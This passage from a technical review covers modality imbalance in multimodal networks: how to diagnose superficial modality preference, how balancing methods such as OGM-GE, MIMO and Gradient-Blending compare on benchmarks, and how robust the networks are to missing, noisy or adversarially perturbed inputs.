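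"Utilisation" is a misleading name for this measure, because a probe detects what a branch encodes, whether or not the network uses it. In the running example's unimodal phase, B's first-layer weight might be 0.01, so the branch's feature is 0.01x_B. A probe can multiply that by 300 and remove all 9 units of error that B can explain, even though B has almost no effect on the network's output. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't depend on the weight that the final classifier gives each branch.

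A large gap can also have more than one cause. On CREMA-D, better training raised the video probe's accuracy by over nine points, so the video branch had been undertrained. On CMU-MOSI, where text alone does nearly as well as all three inputs, the same approach barely changed the gap. The sound and video there may contain less useful information.

### Telling a superficial preference from a justified one

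Low use of a modality can be correct. On a set of tweets with pictures, Hu and colleagues found that text alone classified the sentiment with 94.89 per cent accuracy, pictures alone with 41.95 per cent, and joint networks with between 94.97 and 95.36 per cent. The joint networks made almost no use of the pictures, and there is little reason to want them to use more.

An input that predicts poorly alone can still improve accuracy when combined with another. On SNLI, a model that saw only the premise scored 33.84 per cent, about the same as guessing among three answers, and a model that saw only the hypothesis scored 66.32 per cent. Early fusion of both raised accuracy to 82.47 per cent, about 16 points above the hypothesis alone.

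To judge a preference, one therefore needs four measurements:

1. Find the learning order by blanking each input every few epochs, over several random starts.
2. Measure each modality's predictive value alone by training a separate network on it.
3. Measure its added value given the other modality. Freeze the separately trained branches, train a new output layer on both, and compare the result with the network trained on the other modality alone. Include the joint network in the comparison and use whichever two-input model is better, because frozen branches can miss synergistic information and a joint network can neglect an input.
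4. Shuffle each input of the finished joint network to see whether it uses that input.

If A is the modality learned first, the results can be read as follows.

| Better predictor alone | Does B add value given A? | Does the finished network use B? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Justified preference |
| A | Yes | No | A is the better predictor, but the network neglects B |
| B | Yes | No | Superficial preference that has lasted |
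| B | Yes | Yes | Superficial preference in learning order only |

The running example is in the third row during the unimodal phase and in the fourth once training has finished. There is no row where B is better than A but adds nothing, because extra input can't make the best possible model worse. If B is better, it must add at least the difference in accuracy between the two modalities, so permanently ignoring it would always reduce accuracy on similar data.

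The hand-gesture network probably belongs in the second row. In the baselines of Huang, Wu and Yang, depth alone was slightly more accurate than RGB alone (81.54 per cent against 78.22). In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, joint networks scored 79.81 per cent and the best single-modality networks 77.59. RGB therefore seems to add a little, but much less than its accuracy alone suggests, because the depth video also shows most of what RGB does.

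The second and third measurements should use data like the data the network will be used on in practice. In the coloured digits that Wu and colleagues used, colour matched the digit closely in training but only weakly in validation. Relying on colour would have looked justified on the training images, but on the validation images colour alone scored 41 per cent, the grey image alone 99 and the joint network 45.

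A classifier can be right to favour one modality and still rely on the wrong part of it. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that diagnosed a collapsed lung from an X-ray although the written report ruled it out. The image accounted for 86.8 per cent of the attribution, which can be reasonable because an X-ray can legitimately decide such a case. But the diagnosis changed when the researchers edited a medical tube out of the image, so the classifier had been relying on the tube.

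## Correcting the imbalance during training

A training method can help a slow modality in three ways. It can change how fast one branch grows relative to the other, keep the first modality from removing the signal the second learns from, or let each branch stop training at its own time.

The running example is y = x_A + 3x_B, with a correlation of 0.5 between the inputs. Under joint training, the network learns B at time 1/3, in units of τ ln(1/u0). The table shows the results of the two-stage calculation for some changes in training.

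| Change to training | A learned at | B learned at |
|---|---|---|
| None (joint training) | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Halve branch A's gradient | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Double branch B's gradient | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Train each branch on its own loss | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Halving A's gradient lowers its growth rate from 7 to 3.5. B's rate is 4, so the network now learns B first, before A has removed any of B's signal. Standardising x_A, which halves its values, gives the same times. If the inputs were uncorrelated, slowing A wouldn't help B, because the network would learn B at time 1/3 either way. Doubling B's gradient looks best here because the network finishes learning both modalities sooner.

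### Slowing one branch or speeding up the other

Peng, Wei and colleagues started the work on slowing the dominant branch in 2022 with on-the-fly gradient modulation, or OGM. For a classifier with sound and video, the method calculates how much probability each branch's scores alone would give to the right answer, and takes the ratio:

ρ = probability from sound / probability from video

If the sound branch gives the right answer a score of 0.8 and the video branch gives it 0.2, the ratio ρ is 4. The method then multiplies the sound branch's gradient by a factor below 1 and leaves the video branch's gradient unchanged. It recalculates the ratio throughout training. The full version is called OGM-GE, where GE stands for "generalisation enhancement".

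Slowing a branch's training can lower its accuracy. When Fernando and colleagues tested OGM-GE on the emotion clips of CREMA-D, it raised the video branch's accuracy from 22.69 to 47.82 per cent but lowered the sound branch's from 58.02 to 53.78. On VGGSound, the sound branch's accuracy fell from 42.83 to 32.50 per cent. *Asymmetric Reinforcing against Multi-modal Representation Bias* (2025) reports that most balancing methods leave the dominant modality less accurate than joint training does.

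Vo and colleagues speed up the weaker branch instead. They argue that OGM's ratio is unreliable because it comes from the joint network's own output, which the dominant modality has already shaped. Their method, probe-guided gradient boosting, instead uses the running average accuracies P of their linear probes to calculate a weakness score and a boost for each modality m:

weakness = (P_best − P_m) / (P_best − P_worst + ε)

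boost = 1 + α × weakness, up to a maximum of 2

The method smooths the boost over time and then multiplies the branch's gradient by it. The probes and the scaling add about 1 per cent to training time.

The formula hardly reduces the boost when the modalities are nearly balanced, although Vo and colleagues describe it as fading then. With two modalities, the weaker one's score is its gap divided by the gap plus ε, a tiny number that prevents division by zero, so a gap of 0.017 gives almost the same boost as a gap of 0.268. The smoothed boost fades only if the gap shrinks to about the size of ε or the two branches keep alternating as the weaker one.

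On CREMA-D with three video frames per clip, boosting alone barely helped. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five random starts.

| Dataset | Joint training | Boosting | OGM-GE | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 61.59 ± 0.80 | 62.72 ± 1.65 | 69.14 ± 1.13 | 71.45 ± 1.71 |
| AVE | 86.54 ± 0.42 | 87.41 ± 0.26 | 86.96 ± 0.71 | 87.23 ± 0.58 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 79.05 ± 0.40 | 79.17 ± 0.97 | 77.25 ± 0.79 | 77.33 ± 0.64 |
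| CMU-MOSI | 72.42 ± 0.48 | 71.89 ± 0.82 | 72.68 ± 0.89 | 72.60 ± 0.94 |

The CREMA-D result contradicts the running example, in which speeding up B works better than slowing A. One reason may be that the boost is small. When used alone, the method sets α = 0.5, so the gradient grows by at most half, and only in the layers before fusion. In a two-layer linear branch, that would multiply the growth rate by at most √1.5, an increase of about 22 per cent. Another reason may be that the branches of a classifier share one error signal, so slowing the audio branch leaves more error for the video branch to learn from.

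The extra gain from combining the methods on CREMA-D held up in a larger test with 15 random starts. Adding the boost to OGM-GE raised accuracy by 1.60 points, and the confidence interval excluded zero. But on AVE, with about 4,000 examples and branches trained from scratch, the combination lowered accuracy by 4.56 points, while boosting alone raised it by 0.42. Vo and colleagues attribute the drop to OGM-GE's slowing of training, because neither branch had learned enough to be slowed without harm.

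Both kinds of scaling work better with stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, which cancels most of the scaling. Boosting also treats an uninformative modality the same as an undertrained one, so it would amplify an input that was pure noise.

### Giving each modality its own loss

Another approach attaches an extra output layer to each branch and trains it to predict the target from that modality alone. In the running example, B's growth rate under joint training falls from 4 to 2.25 once the network has learned A. With a separate loss, it stays at 4 because A no longer removes part of B's signal. The network therefore learns B at time 1/4 instead of 1/3, which is 1.15τ instead of 1.54τ with starting weights of 0.01.

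The benefit of separate training depends on the correlation between the inputs. If the correlation is 0.9, separate training learns B at time 0.21, and joint training learns it at 0.96. If B duplicates A, only separate training learns B, which is useful when B is a backup. If the inputs are uncorrelated, separate training makes no difference. It can slow learning when the inputs partly cancel each other's effects. At a correlation of −0.5, joint training learns B first, which uncovers A's effect, and then learns A at time 2/3, while separate training takes until time 1 to learn A.

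When the modalities are correlated, a branch trained alone also learns part of the other modality's effect. At a correlation of 0.5, the separate multipliers end at 1.75 for A and 4 for B instead of 1 and 3. Adding the two predictions gives a squared error of 4.75, although a joint network can reach zero. An output layer trained on both branches corrects this by scaling A's prediction by 4/7 and B's by 3/4.

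Many methods keep the joint loss and add a separate loss for each modality. The simplest version, with equal weights, gives mixed results. Wei, Luo and Luo (2025) found in *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* that adding separate losses raised accuracy on CREMA-D from 58.83 to 67.20 per cent. Fernando and colleagues got a smaller gain there, from 60.26 to 65.50, and almost none on Kinetics-Sounds, from 59.83 to 60.73. On the full Kinetics dataset, Wang and colleagues found that equal weights lowered accuracy from 71.7 to 70.8.

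Wu and colleagues had an earlier way of making a branch learn from its own input in their intermediate-fusion networks. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Train normally for one epoch, recording the conditional learning speed of each modality.
2. Calculate d, the difference between the two speeds.
3. If d is larger than a chosen tolerance in either direction, take five "re-balancing" steps for the slower modality. In these steps, its branch receives only averages from the fusion modules, much as in the test of conditional utilisation.
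4. Take a normal step, update the speeds and check again.

On the coloured digits, accuracy rose from 45.26 to 91.01 per cent, still well below that of a network given only the grey images. The gains on less artificial data were small. For objects seen from the front and rear, accuracy rose from 90.09 to 91.37 per cent, but choosing the re-balancing steps at random gave 91.36, so measuring the speeds added nothing. For hand gestures, the rise from 79.81 to 80.22 per cent was smaller than the variation between runs.

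### Putting the worst modality first

Fernando and colleagues designed their method, MIMO, with superficial modality preference in mind. They wanted to keep a network from concentrating on a modality merely because it learns that one quickly. Their loss is

L = L_joint + λ max(L_A − L_A*, L_B − L_B*)

L_A is the loss of modality A's own output layer, and L_A* is the lowest loss that A can reach alone. The difference, L_A − L_A*, measures how much A still has to learn. The extra term therefore always applies to the modality furthest from its own best result.

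In the running example with uncorrelated inputs, these gaps start at 4 for A and 9 for B, the predictive value of each modality on its own. MIMO therefore helps B, the better predictor, first, even though joint training would learn A first. Once B's gap falls below A's, MIMO helps A instead.

A sudden switch between modalities would make the loss hard to minimise, so MIMO replaces the maximum with a smooth version. Each modality gets a share of λ proportional to e^(gap/μ). In the example, B would initially get more than 99 per cent of λ with μ = 1. If μ is too large, the shares become nearly equal and performance drops.

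| Dataset | Joint training, % | OGM-GE, % | MMPareto, % | MIMO, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 60.26 ± 0.84 | 74.49 ± 0.65 | 68.67 ± 0.97 | 75.96 ± 0.83 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 59.83 ± 1.78 | 63.73 ± 1.37 | 68.60 ± 1.41 | 69.60 ± 1.41 |
| VGGSound | 60.8 ± 0.13 | 62.13 ± 1.31 | 66.07 ± 1.04 | 69.10 ± 1.13 |
| UR-Funny (humour) | 63.10 ± 0.59 | – | 63.94 ± 0.53 | 64.54 ± 0.86 |

MMPareto also uses separate losses, but at every step it looks for an update direction that improves all of them. That search is slow. On VGGSound, the balancing part of MMPareto took about 20 times as long as MIMO's. On CREMA-D, MIMO was about as fast as joint training.

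MIMO clearly beats joint training on the three sound-and-video datasets. On UR-Funny, it shows no clear gain over text alone, which scored 63.74 ± 1.59.

On CREMA-D, the full network scored more than ten points higher with MIMO than with equal weights, and better branches can't be the whole reason. The video branch scored 59.66 per cent with equal weights and 59.76 with MIMO, while the sound branch fell from 58.80 to 55.60. MIMO also worked best with λ at 10 or more. In a two-layer linear network, λ = 10 makes the favoured branch grow about ten times as fast, so it would be worth checking how much of the gain a higher learning rate alone could provide.

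### Training the branches in turn

The separate losses can also replace joint training. One option is to train each branch to completion, freeze both, and fit an output layer on top of them. Another is to alternate training between the branches, as MLA and ReconBoost do. Huang, Wu and Yang group these two methods together because both train the modalities separately while still passing some information between them.

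MLA updates one modality at a time but keeps a shared prediction layer, and it adjusts how it combines the modalities for each example. ReconBoost is based on boosting, in which each new model corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In the running example, a B branch trained only on A's errors would grow at a rate of 2.25 instead of 4. This would keep it from absorbing A's effect, but it would lose the speed advantage of a separate loss.

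Wei, Luo and Luo tested MLA with the same encoders and number of epochs as their other methods. MLA raised accuracy from 58.83 to 73.21 per cent on CREMA-D, from 64.97 to 69.62 on Kinetics-Sounds and from 66.15 to 70.92 on AVE. None of the gradient-scaling methods gained as much in the same tests.

Separate training can miss synergistic information, however. In an XOR task with one number in each modality, neither branch would learn anything alone.

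### Weighting each modality by how much it overfits

Letting each branch stop at its own time is a natural answer to overfitting, but the simple version has not done well. In Fernando and colleagues' tests, modality-specific early stopping scored 57.96 per cent on CREMA-D, below joint training. Gradient-Blending, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead gives less weight to a modality that overfits. It uses a loss for each modality and one for the joint prediction:

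L = w_picture L_picture + w_sound L_sound + w_joint L_joint

The weights come from short trial runs:

1. Set aside part of the training data for validation.
2. Train the picture network, the sound network and the joint network separately for some epochs.
3. For each, measure G, the fall in validation loss, and O, the growth in overfitting.
4. Make each weight proportional to G/O², and scale the weights to add up to 1.

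If two modalities improve equally on validation data but one overfits four times as much, the one that overfits more gets a sixteenth of the other's weight. The formula minimises the expected square of the overfitting-to-generalisation ratio, provided the overfitting of each loss is unrelated to that of the others.

On Kinetics, the weights were 0.630 for the picture, 0.014 for sound and 0.356 for the joint loss. Equal weights did poorly there because they gave a third of the total to sound, which overfits badly. The offline version calculates the weights once. The online version recalculates them after the first ten epochs and every five epochs after that.

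| Training on Kinetics | Video accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Joint training | 71.7 |
| Picture only | 72.6 |
| Gradient-Blending, offline | 74.7 |
| Gradient-Blending, online | 75.8 |

The offline method also helped with Adam, raising accuracy from 66.4 to 72.1 per cent. It gained only 0.8 points when the network combined the modalities at a middle layer, which had already reduced the overfitting. On a smaller set of sound events, the calculated weights were nearly equal, and Gradient-Blending and equal weighting gave nearly the same results. The main drawback is the extra computation for the trial runs, though Wang and colleagues found that a small subset of the data is enough to estimate the weights.

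### The case against equal use

Many of these methods treat unequal use of the modalities as a fault. Wei, Luo and Luo object that a better modality should count for more. If two predictions have independent errors, the weighted average with the lowest variance weights each prediction in inverse proportion to its variance. For variances of 1 and 3, the best weights are 0.75 and 0.25, which give a combined variance of 0.75, compared with 1 for equal weights.

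Their experiments support the objection in two ways. First, on CREMA-D, where the sound branch was already ahead of the video branch in the joint network, they made the sound branch's gradient five times as large. Accuracy rose, even though this is the opposite of what a balancing method would do. Second, OGM-GE and two other balancing methods did slightly worse than joint training on AVE, where sound is much the better modality.

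The first experiment is hard to interpret because joint training can leave even the leading branch undertrained, so a larger gradient for both branches might have helped just as much. The variance formula describes how to combine two finished predictions, not how fast to train each branch.

Asymmetric representation learning estimates each modality's variance from the entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. It increases the gradients of the modality branches by different amounts so that their contributions match the ratio estimated from these variances, and it adds a separate loss for each modality. Accuracy rose to 76.61 per cent on CREMA-D, 74.28 on Kinetics-Sounds and 72.89 on AVE, the highest of the methods compared. Both changes contributed to the result on CREMA-D, where the unequal gradients alone gave 70.23 per cent and the separate losses alone gave 67.20.

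Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forced Modality Balance*, similarly argue for "intrinsic information budgets". They train each modality alone and measure its average confidence, B, which is 1 minus its normalised entropy. Each modality's budget is proportional to e^(B/0.07), so a modality whose confidence is 0.1 higher than the other's gets about four times the budget. The budgets control how strongly training pulls the weaker modality towards the class averages of the stronger one, and also affect the weights in the final prediction.

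The full method scored 86.45 per cent on CREMA-D, 76.04 on Kinetics-Sounds and 78.23 on AVE. Xiong and colleagues claim the best result on all three, but another method, GGDM, scored 87.10 on CREMA-D. Replacing the budgets with equal ones lowered the scores by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, while removing the pull towards the class averages lowered them by 2.7 to 4.1. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't come from the budgets. The estimate behind the budgets can also be wrong when a modality overfits, as sound did on Kinetics-Sounds, because it uses confidence on the training examples.

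Better evidence against equal use comes from Xu and colleagues, who varied the strength of two balancing methods on CREMA-D. As the modalities' contributions became more equal, accuracy rose and then fell, and at the most equal setting it could be lower than with joint training. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Multimodal Negative Learning*. When they trained the video branch to match the sound branch's predictions, it began to fail on clips that it had previously got right and the sound branch had got wrong, which are the clips where a second modality is most useful.

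A modality can appear low-quality because the network hasn't learned it yet. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* that weighting by measured quality then penalises the modality twice, once in training and again in the prediction. In a classifier, a branch whose logits are still close to zero gives every class about the same probability, so its entropy is high. A method that treats high entropy as a sign of low quality would give that branch a low weight, even if it could become the better predictor.

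Wei, Zhang and colleagues divide each modality's weight by how much the network already depends on it. If two modalities seem equally reliable but the network depends four times as much on sound as on video, video gets 0.8 of the weight and sound gets 0.2. This method could overcorrect if the network depends on sound for a good reason.

Equal use of the modalities is a poor training target, but it is also hard to judge from the joint network how much each modality should contribute. A more sensible aim is for each branch to come close to the accuracy it reaches when trained alone, and for the output layer to then set its weight.

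### Whether the gains survive a common setup

Several studies have tested the same methods on CREMA-D. The table gives the change in accuracy from each study's own joint-training baseline. AGM is another method that slows the dominant branch, using a Shapley-based estimate of each modality's contribution.

| Tested by | Joint training, % | OGM | AGM | Gradient-Blending | MMPareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
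| Xiong and colleagues | 70.83 | +0.3 | +7.0 | +2.6 | +7.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | 65.50 | +2.3 | +6.1 | +6.1 | +14.5 |
| Vo and colleagues | 61.59 | +7.6 | −4.2 | −0.5 | +3.9 |
| Fernando and colleagues | 60.26 | +14.2 | −13.6 | – | +8.4 |
| Wei, Luo and Luo | 58.83 | +5.5 | +8.4 | +10.0 | +11.4 |

OGM's gain ranges from 0.3 to 14.2 points, while AGM clearly improved results in some cases and made them much worse in others. Only MMPareto improved results by several points every time. The studies used different encoders, numbers of video frames and training schedules, so a gain reported in one study only weakly predicts the gain in another.

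Xu and colleagues' benchmark is the broadest comparison, covering 17 methods on seven datasets. Within each dataset, every method uses the same encoders, optimiser, learning rate and number of epochs.

| Dataset | Best modality alone, % | Joint training, % | OGM, % | Gradient-Blending, % | MLA, % | MMPareto, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 59.38 | 65.50 | 67.76 | 71.59 | 72.30 | 79.97 |
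| Kinetics-Sounds | 55.06 | 65.63 | 67.04 | 68.82 | 69.05 | 74.55 |
| UCF-101 | 78.60 | 81.80 | 82.07 | 85.01 | 85.38 | 85.30 |
| Food-101 | 86.19 | 91.65 | 91.81 | 92.56 | 93.14 | 92.82 |
| BalancedAV | 65.34 | 73.33 | 73.83 | 74.19 | 73.80 | 75.26 |
| VGGSound | 41.27 | 48.08 | 48.25 | 51.41 | 49.99 | 49.35 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 80.58 | 78.99 | 80.45 | 79.64 | 78.65 | 81.18 |

Most gains remain in this setup, but outside CREMA-D and Kinetics-Sounds they are usually below four points, and OGM's are below one point on four datasets. Methods that change the loss needed about half as much computation on average as those that change the optimisation, such as OGM and ReconBoost. MMPareto has the best accuracy on three of the seven datasets, though it shares an author with the benchmark, which may matter.

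The fixed learning rate may suit one method better than another, so even a shared setup does not ensure equal tuning. Vo and colleagues likewise ran rival methods with their published settings. None of these comparisons gave joint training and every correction the same number of attempts at finding good settings, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain with equal tuning.

A simple control gives some reason to doubt corrections such as MMPareto. In *Before Fusion, Ask What to Keep*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added a small ordinary network before the fusion layer. On CMU-MOSEI, it scored 82.98 per cent, compared with 82.79 for MMPareto and 82.55 for simply joining the features.

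CMU-MOSEI also shows that sometimes there is little to rebalance. In Xu and colleagues' tests, sound alone and video alone each reached about 71 per cent accuracy and an F1 score of about 42, roughly what a two-class model would get by always choosing the more common answer. Text alone reached 80.58 per cent accuracy, and only three of the 16 methods tested on the dataset did better.

### Choosing a correction

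These steps go from the cheapest correction to the most complicated:

1. **Set fair baselines.** Train the networks needed to judge a preference: each modality alone, both jointly, and both with frozen branches. Tune the learning rate of the joint network as carefully as you would tune any correction.
2. **Drop a modality** if neither two-input model beats the other modality alone on validation data. Keep it if it has to serve as a backup or is useful in conditions that the validation data don't cover. If the joint network already uses both modalities well, no correction is needed.
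3. **Rescale the inputs** if the network first learns a modality with large or redundant inputs but less predictive value. Standardise single readings and correct for redundancy, using whitening only if there are plenty of examples. Then check whether the order has changed. With Adam, expect less effect.
4. **Train the branches separately** if a modality does well alone but poorly inside the joint network, and the frozen branches do at least as well together as the joint network does. This also lets each branch stop at its own best validation score. Always train the final output layer on both branches.
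5. **Rebalance joint training** if the joint network beats the frozen branches, since it has probably learned useful combinations. Begin with a separate loss for each modality at equal weight. If one modality overfits, use Gradient-Blending's weights, and if one lags far behind its own best result, try MIMO. Moving the fusion point earlier is another option. Slow the leading branch only if these fail, and avoid doing so when both branches are learning from scratch on a few thousand examples.
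6. **Choose the strength of the correction by validation accuracy.** Stop increasing it when accuracy stops rising, even if the network still uses one modality more than the other.

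## Testing the model when an input fails or the data change

A jointly trained network can rely on one input and still do well on ordinary test data, where both inputs work and relate to each other as they did in training. Other conditions need separate tests, because a network can pass one and fail another. An input may be missing, as when a microphone fails. It may be corrupted by noise or by someone trying to fool the network. Or both inputs may work while the relation between them has changed.

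### The running example under all three tests

Suppose the network for y = x_A + 3x_B trains on inputs with a correlation of 0.5. If training stops in the unimodal phase, its multipliers are 1.75 for A and about zero for B. If training finishes, they are 1 and 3. The table gives the squared error of both networks, calculated from the formulas, not measured in an experiment. In the noisy rows, the noise has half the variance of the input.

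| Condition in the test | Stopped in the unimodal phase | Fully trained | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 6.75 | 0 | 19 |
| A missing (reads zero) | 19 | 4 | 19 |
| B missing (reads zero) | 6.75 | 9 | 19 |
| A noisy | 12.9 | 2 | 19 |
| B noisy | 6.75 | 4.5 | 19 |
| Correlation of 0 | 11.25 | 0 | 13 |
| Correlation of −0.5 | 15.75 | 0 | 7 |

When the correlation changes to ρ, the error of the network that stopped training early is 11.25 − 9ρ, while the error from always predicting zero is 13 + 12ρ. The network is therefore worse than always predicting zero when the correlation is below about −0.08. Mis-attribution is only part of the reason. If A's multiplier were corrected to 1, the network's error would be 9 at every correlation, which is still more than the error of 7 from always predicting zero when ρ = −0.5.

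The fully trained network has no error at any correlation because the rule connecting the inputs to the target hasn't changed. But when B is missing, its error is 9, compared with 6.75 for the other network, because it no longer uses A as a substitute for B.

### When an input is missing

In *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (2024), Yang, Wei and colleagues trained late-fusion networks on the sound and pictures of Kinetics-Sounds. They then removed or attacked one input at a time. An attack is a small change to the input, calculated from the network's gradients to produce a wrong answer.

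| Training method | Both intact, % | Sound removed, % | Picture removed, % | Sound attacked, % | Picture attacked, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 64.3 | 23.0 | 48.0 | 11.0 | 61.6 |
| OGM | 65.1 | 20.7 | 46.3 | 11.6 | 62.4 |
| Gradient-Blending | 70.4 | 43.0 | 48.3 | 15.7 | 65.6 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 59.1 | 56.0 | 32.7 | 68.2 |

Removing the sound lowered the ordinary joint network's accuracy by 41 points, and removing the picture lowered it by 16. Gradient-Blending nearly doubled the accuracy without sound, whereas OGM, which slows the dominant branch's training, slightly reduced it. CRMT, the researchers' own method, first trains the branches to separate the right class more clearly from the others, with most emphasis on the branch that does this worst, and then adjusts how much each branch counts.

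If the system can detect that an input has failed, it could also switch to a network trained on the other input alone. Fernando and colleagues trained a video-only network that reached 61.04 per cent on CREMA-D, slightly more than the video branch after training with MIMO. A separate network would therefore be at least as good a backup, though it takes extra memory.

Inputs can also be missing during training, some more often than others. *BALM* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests this case on IEMOCAP, a set of emotional conversations with sound, language and video. Its method rescales the features of each modality and slows the branches that are learning fastest. The table shows the method's effect on MMGCN, an existing emotion-recognition network.

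| Sound, language and video missing, % of examples | MMGCN, % | MMGCN with BALM, % |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 90 | 68.02 | 65.87 |
| 10, 90, 10 | 52.74 | 58.72 |
| 90, 10, 10 | 64.82 | 66.24 |

Each row has the same total amount of missing data, but losing most of the language does far more harm than losing most of the video. BALM helps most when the language is mostly missing, but it lowers accuracy by about two points when the video is mostly missing. The paper obscures this drop by comparing BALM with the average of MMGCN and a weaker network.

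Ada2I, a method designed to balance the modalities, shows a similar pattern in milder conditions. It beat plain MMGCN in only two of six settings, the two where 70 per cent of the language data was missing. The two methods use different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### When an input is noisy or attacked

When an input is noisy, the best weight to give it depends on the amount of noise. In the running example, if the noise in B has variance v, the fully trained network's error is 9v. Once v exceeds 0.75, that network does worse than the one that ignores B. A network trained with noise of variance 0.75 would do better than either at that noise level, with an error of 3.4. Its multipliers would be about 1.38 for A and 1.5 for B, so it would still use B, but half as strongly as the fully trained network does.

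Real noise varies from one example to the next, so some methods estimate it for each example. Wei, Zhang and colleagues tested their method of this kind with noise in half of the data. On CREMA-D, moderate Gaussian noise lowered the score of an ordinary late-fusion network from 58.83 to 49.49 per cent, but lowered theirs only from 70.02 to 67.53 per cent. Their network trains on noisy inputs in its second stage, which may explain part of the difference.

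They also measured how much the network's output changed when they removed each input, and found that the network relied about four times as much on sound as on video. Under moderate noise, accuracy fell from 67.53 to 64.10 per cent without the method's correction for this reliance, and to 64.60 per cent without the noise estimator, so the two parts mattered about equally.

Attacks are harder to resist because the attacker chooses the weakest point. In the Kinetics-Sounds table, attacking the sound did more damage than removing it, because an attacked sound gives the network false evidence rather than none. CRMT's network lost about as much accuracy without the sound as without the picture, but attacking the sound still did much more harm than attacking the picture. A network can therefore rely equally on two inputs and still be more vulnerable to attacks on one of them. The attacks had the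 same numerical size, but changes of that size may not be equally noticeable in a sound recording and a photograph.

*Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on five fake-news detectors that read a post's text and image. The image was usually the vulnerable input. All five detectors exceeded 70 per cent accuracy on unaltered posts and fell to nearly 40 per cent when the researchers attacked both inputs. The researchers argue that a detector biased towards one modality is easier to fool because an attacker needs to change only that modality. In one example, a patch on the image did not fool the detector until one word of the text was also changed.

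### When a cue stops predicting the answer

In the coloured-digit experiment described earlier, colour revealed the digit in training but not in the test. Colour is like an x_A with no effect of its own, so all of the network's reliance on it is mis-attribution. Guo and colleagues found the problem in several kinds of network. Accuracy fell from 99.18 to 55.55 per cent in a simple fully connected network, and from 99.36 to 57.39 per cent in LeNet, a small image network. The mistakes reflected how colours and digits were paired in training. For example, the networks misread many blue digits as 0, the most common blue digit in the training data.

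The strength of a text cue also depends on the kind of question. When the usual answers changed in visual question answering, LXMERT's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 88.34 to 46.70 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. This resembles the running example at a correlation of −0.5, where a reversed cue is worse than no cue. On questions answered with something other than yes, no or a number, accuracy fell only from 65.78 to 61.20 per cent.

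A random split of the data can't reveal such failures, so the test needs a split like the one in VQA-CP. If the cue can't be separated from the rest of the input, the only realistic test may be to collect new data from another place or period.

### Robot arms that neglected their cameras

In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how much networks controlling robot arms relied on one input. The networks learned to imitate expert demonstrations from camera images and proprioception, the robot's own readings of its gripper's position, angle and opening. The gripper started every test in the same place, but the object's starting position varied, so only the camera could show where to reach.

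Adding proprioception to the camera input reduced the robots' average success rate across eight simulated tasks from 72.6 to 62.8 per cent. The researchers explain that proprioception lowers the training loss faster, so the network learns too little from the images.

To find out when this mattered, they let a camera-only network control the arm and replaced its actions with those of the two-input network for ten time steps. The switch made little difference while the arm continued a movement, but caused many more failures when the arm had to start a new one, such as locating the base of an object to be assembled.

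They then placed the objects in positions outside the range used in training.

| Task | Camera only, usual → new positions, % | Both inputs, usual → new positions, % | Both inputs with GAP, usual → new positions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 82.6 → 78 | 74.6 → 62 | 94.2 → 88 |
| Picking from a bin | 63.2 → 59 | 48.8 → 32 | 70.4 → 67 |
| Stacking | 65.8 → 63 | 54.6 → 49 | 77.6 → 72 |
| Threading | 43.6 → 32 | 33.2 → 28 | 53.0 → 49 |

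The researchers' correction, GAP, reduces the gradient of the proprioception branch when the arm is probably changing its movement. With GAP, using both inputs worked better than using the camera alone, so the proprioception was useful. On a real arm that had to handle a cube in new positions, the camera-only network succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts, the ordinary two-input network in 7 and the one with GAP in 15. The samples are small, but the results agree with the simulations.

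The reason GAP works is less clear. The published algorithm averages its estimate of the movement changes over each batch of 128 examples. If a batch mixes random moments, that average hardly varies, so GAP slows the proprioception branch by a nearly constant factor. The simulated experiments used Adam, which would cancel most of that factor if GAP applied it to the gradient. Giving the branch a lower learning rate throughout would be a useful control. Hiding proprioception at random during training raised the average success rate to 73.3 per cent, compared with 80.7 per cent for GAP.

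### When balance makes a network more robust

Yang and colleagues derived a minimum size for any attack that can change a late-fusion network's answer. In the version by Gong and colleagues, the size is at least

(w_A m_A + w_B m_B) / √((w_A s_A)² + (w_B s_B)²)

Here w_A is the weight on modality A's prediction, and m_A is that prediction's margin, the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The sensitivity s_A is the most this margin can change per unit change in the input. If an attacker can change only A, the denominator is w_A s_A.

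This formula gives one reason to balance the branches. A neglected branch has a small margin, and training it better can increase the total margin an attacker has to overcome. Gong and colleagues conclude that larger margins make a network more robust, but this holds only if the sensitivities don't grow as well. For example, doubling every score doubles both the margins and the sensitivities, which leaves the minimum unchanged.

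For fixed branches, the formula gives each modality a best weight proportional to m/s², so equal weights are not generally best. Suppose sound and picture both have a margin of 4, but the sound's sensitivity is 4 and the picture's is 1. The minimum attack size is 1.94 with equal weights and 4.12 when the picture has 16 times the sound's weight, so the network is safer when it relies mainly on the input that is harder to disturb.

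Yang and colleagues also found mixed results. They attacked both inputs at once on three datasets, and the table shows accuracy under the stronger of their two attacks. PMR is a balancing method that speeds up learning in the slower branch, and adversarial training includes attacked examples in the training data.

| Training method | Kinetics-Sounds, % | UCF101, % | VGGSound, % |
|---|---|---|---|
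| Joint training | 26.8 | 43.1 | 5.6 |
| OGM | 27.0 | 37.7 | 6.9 |
| PMR | 33.1 | 29.2 | 5.9 |
| Gradient-Blending | 34.4 | 20.5 | 17.4 |
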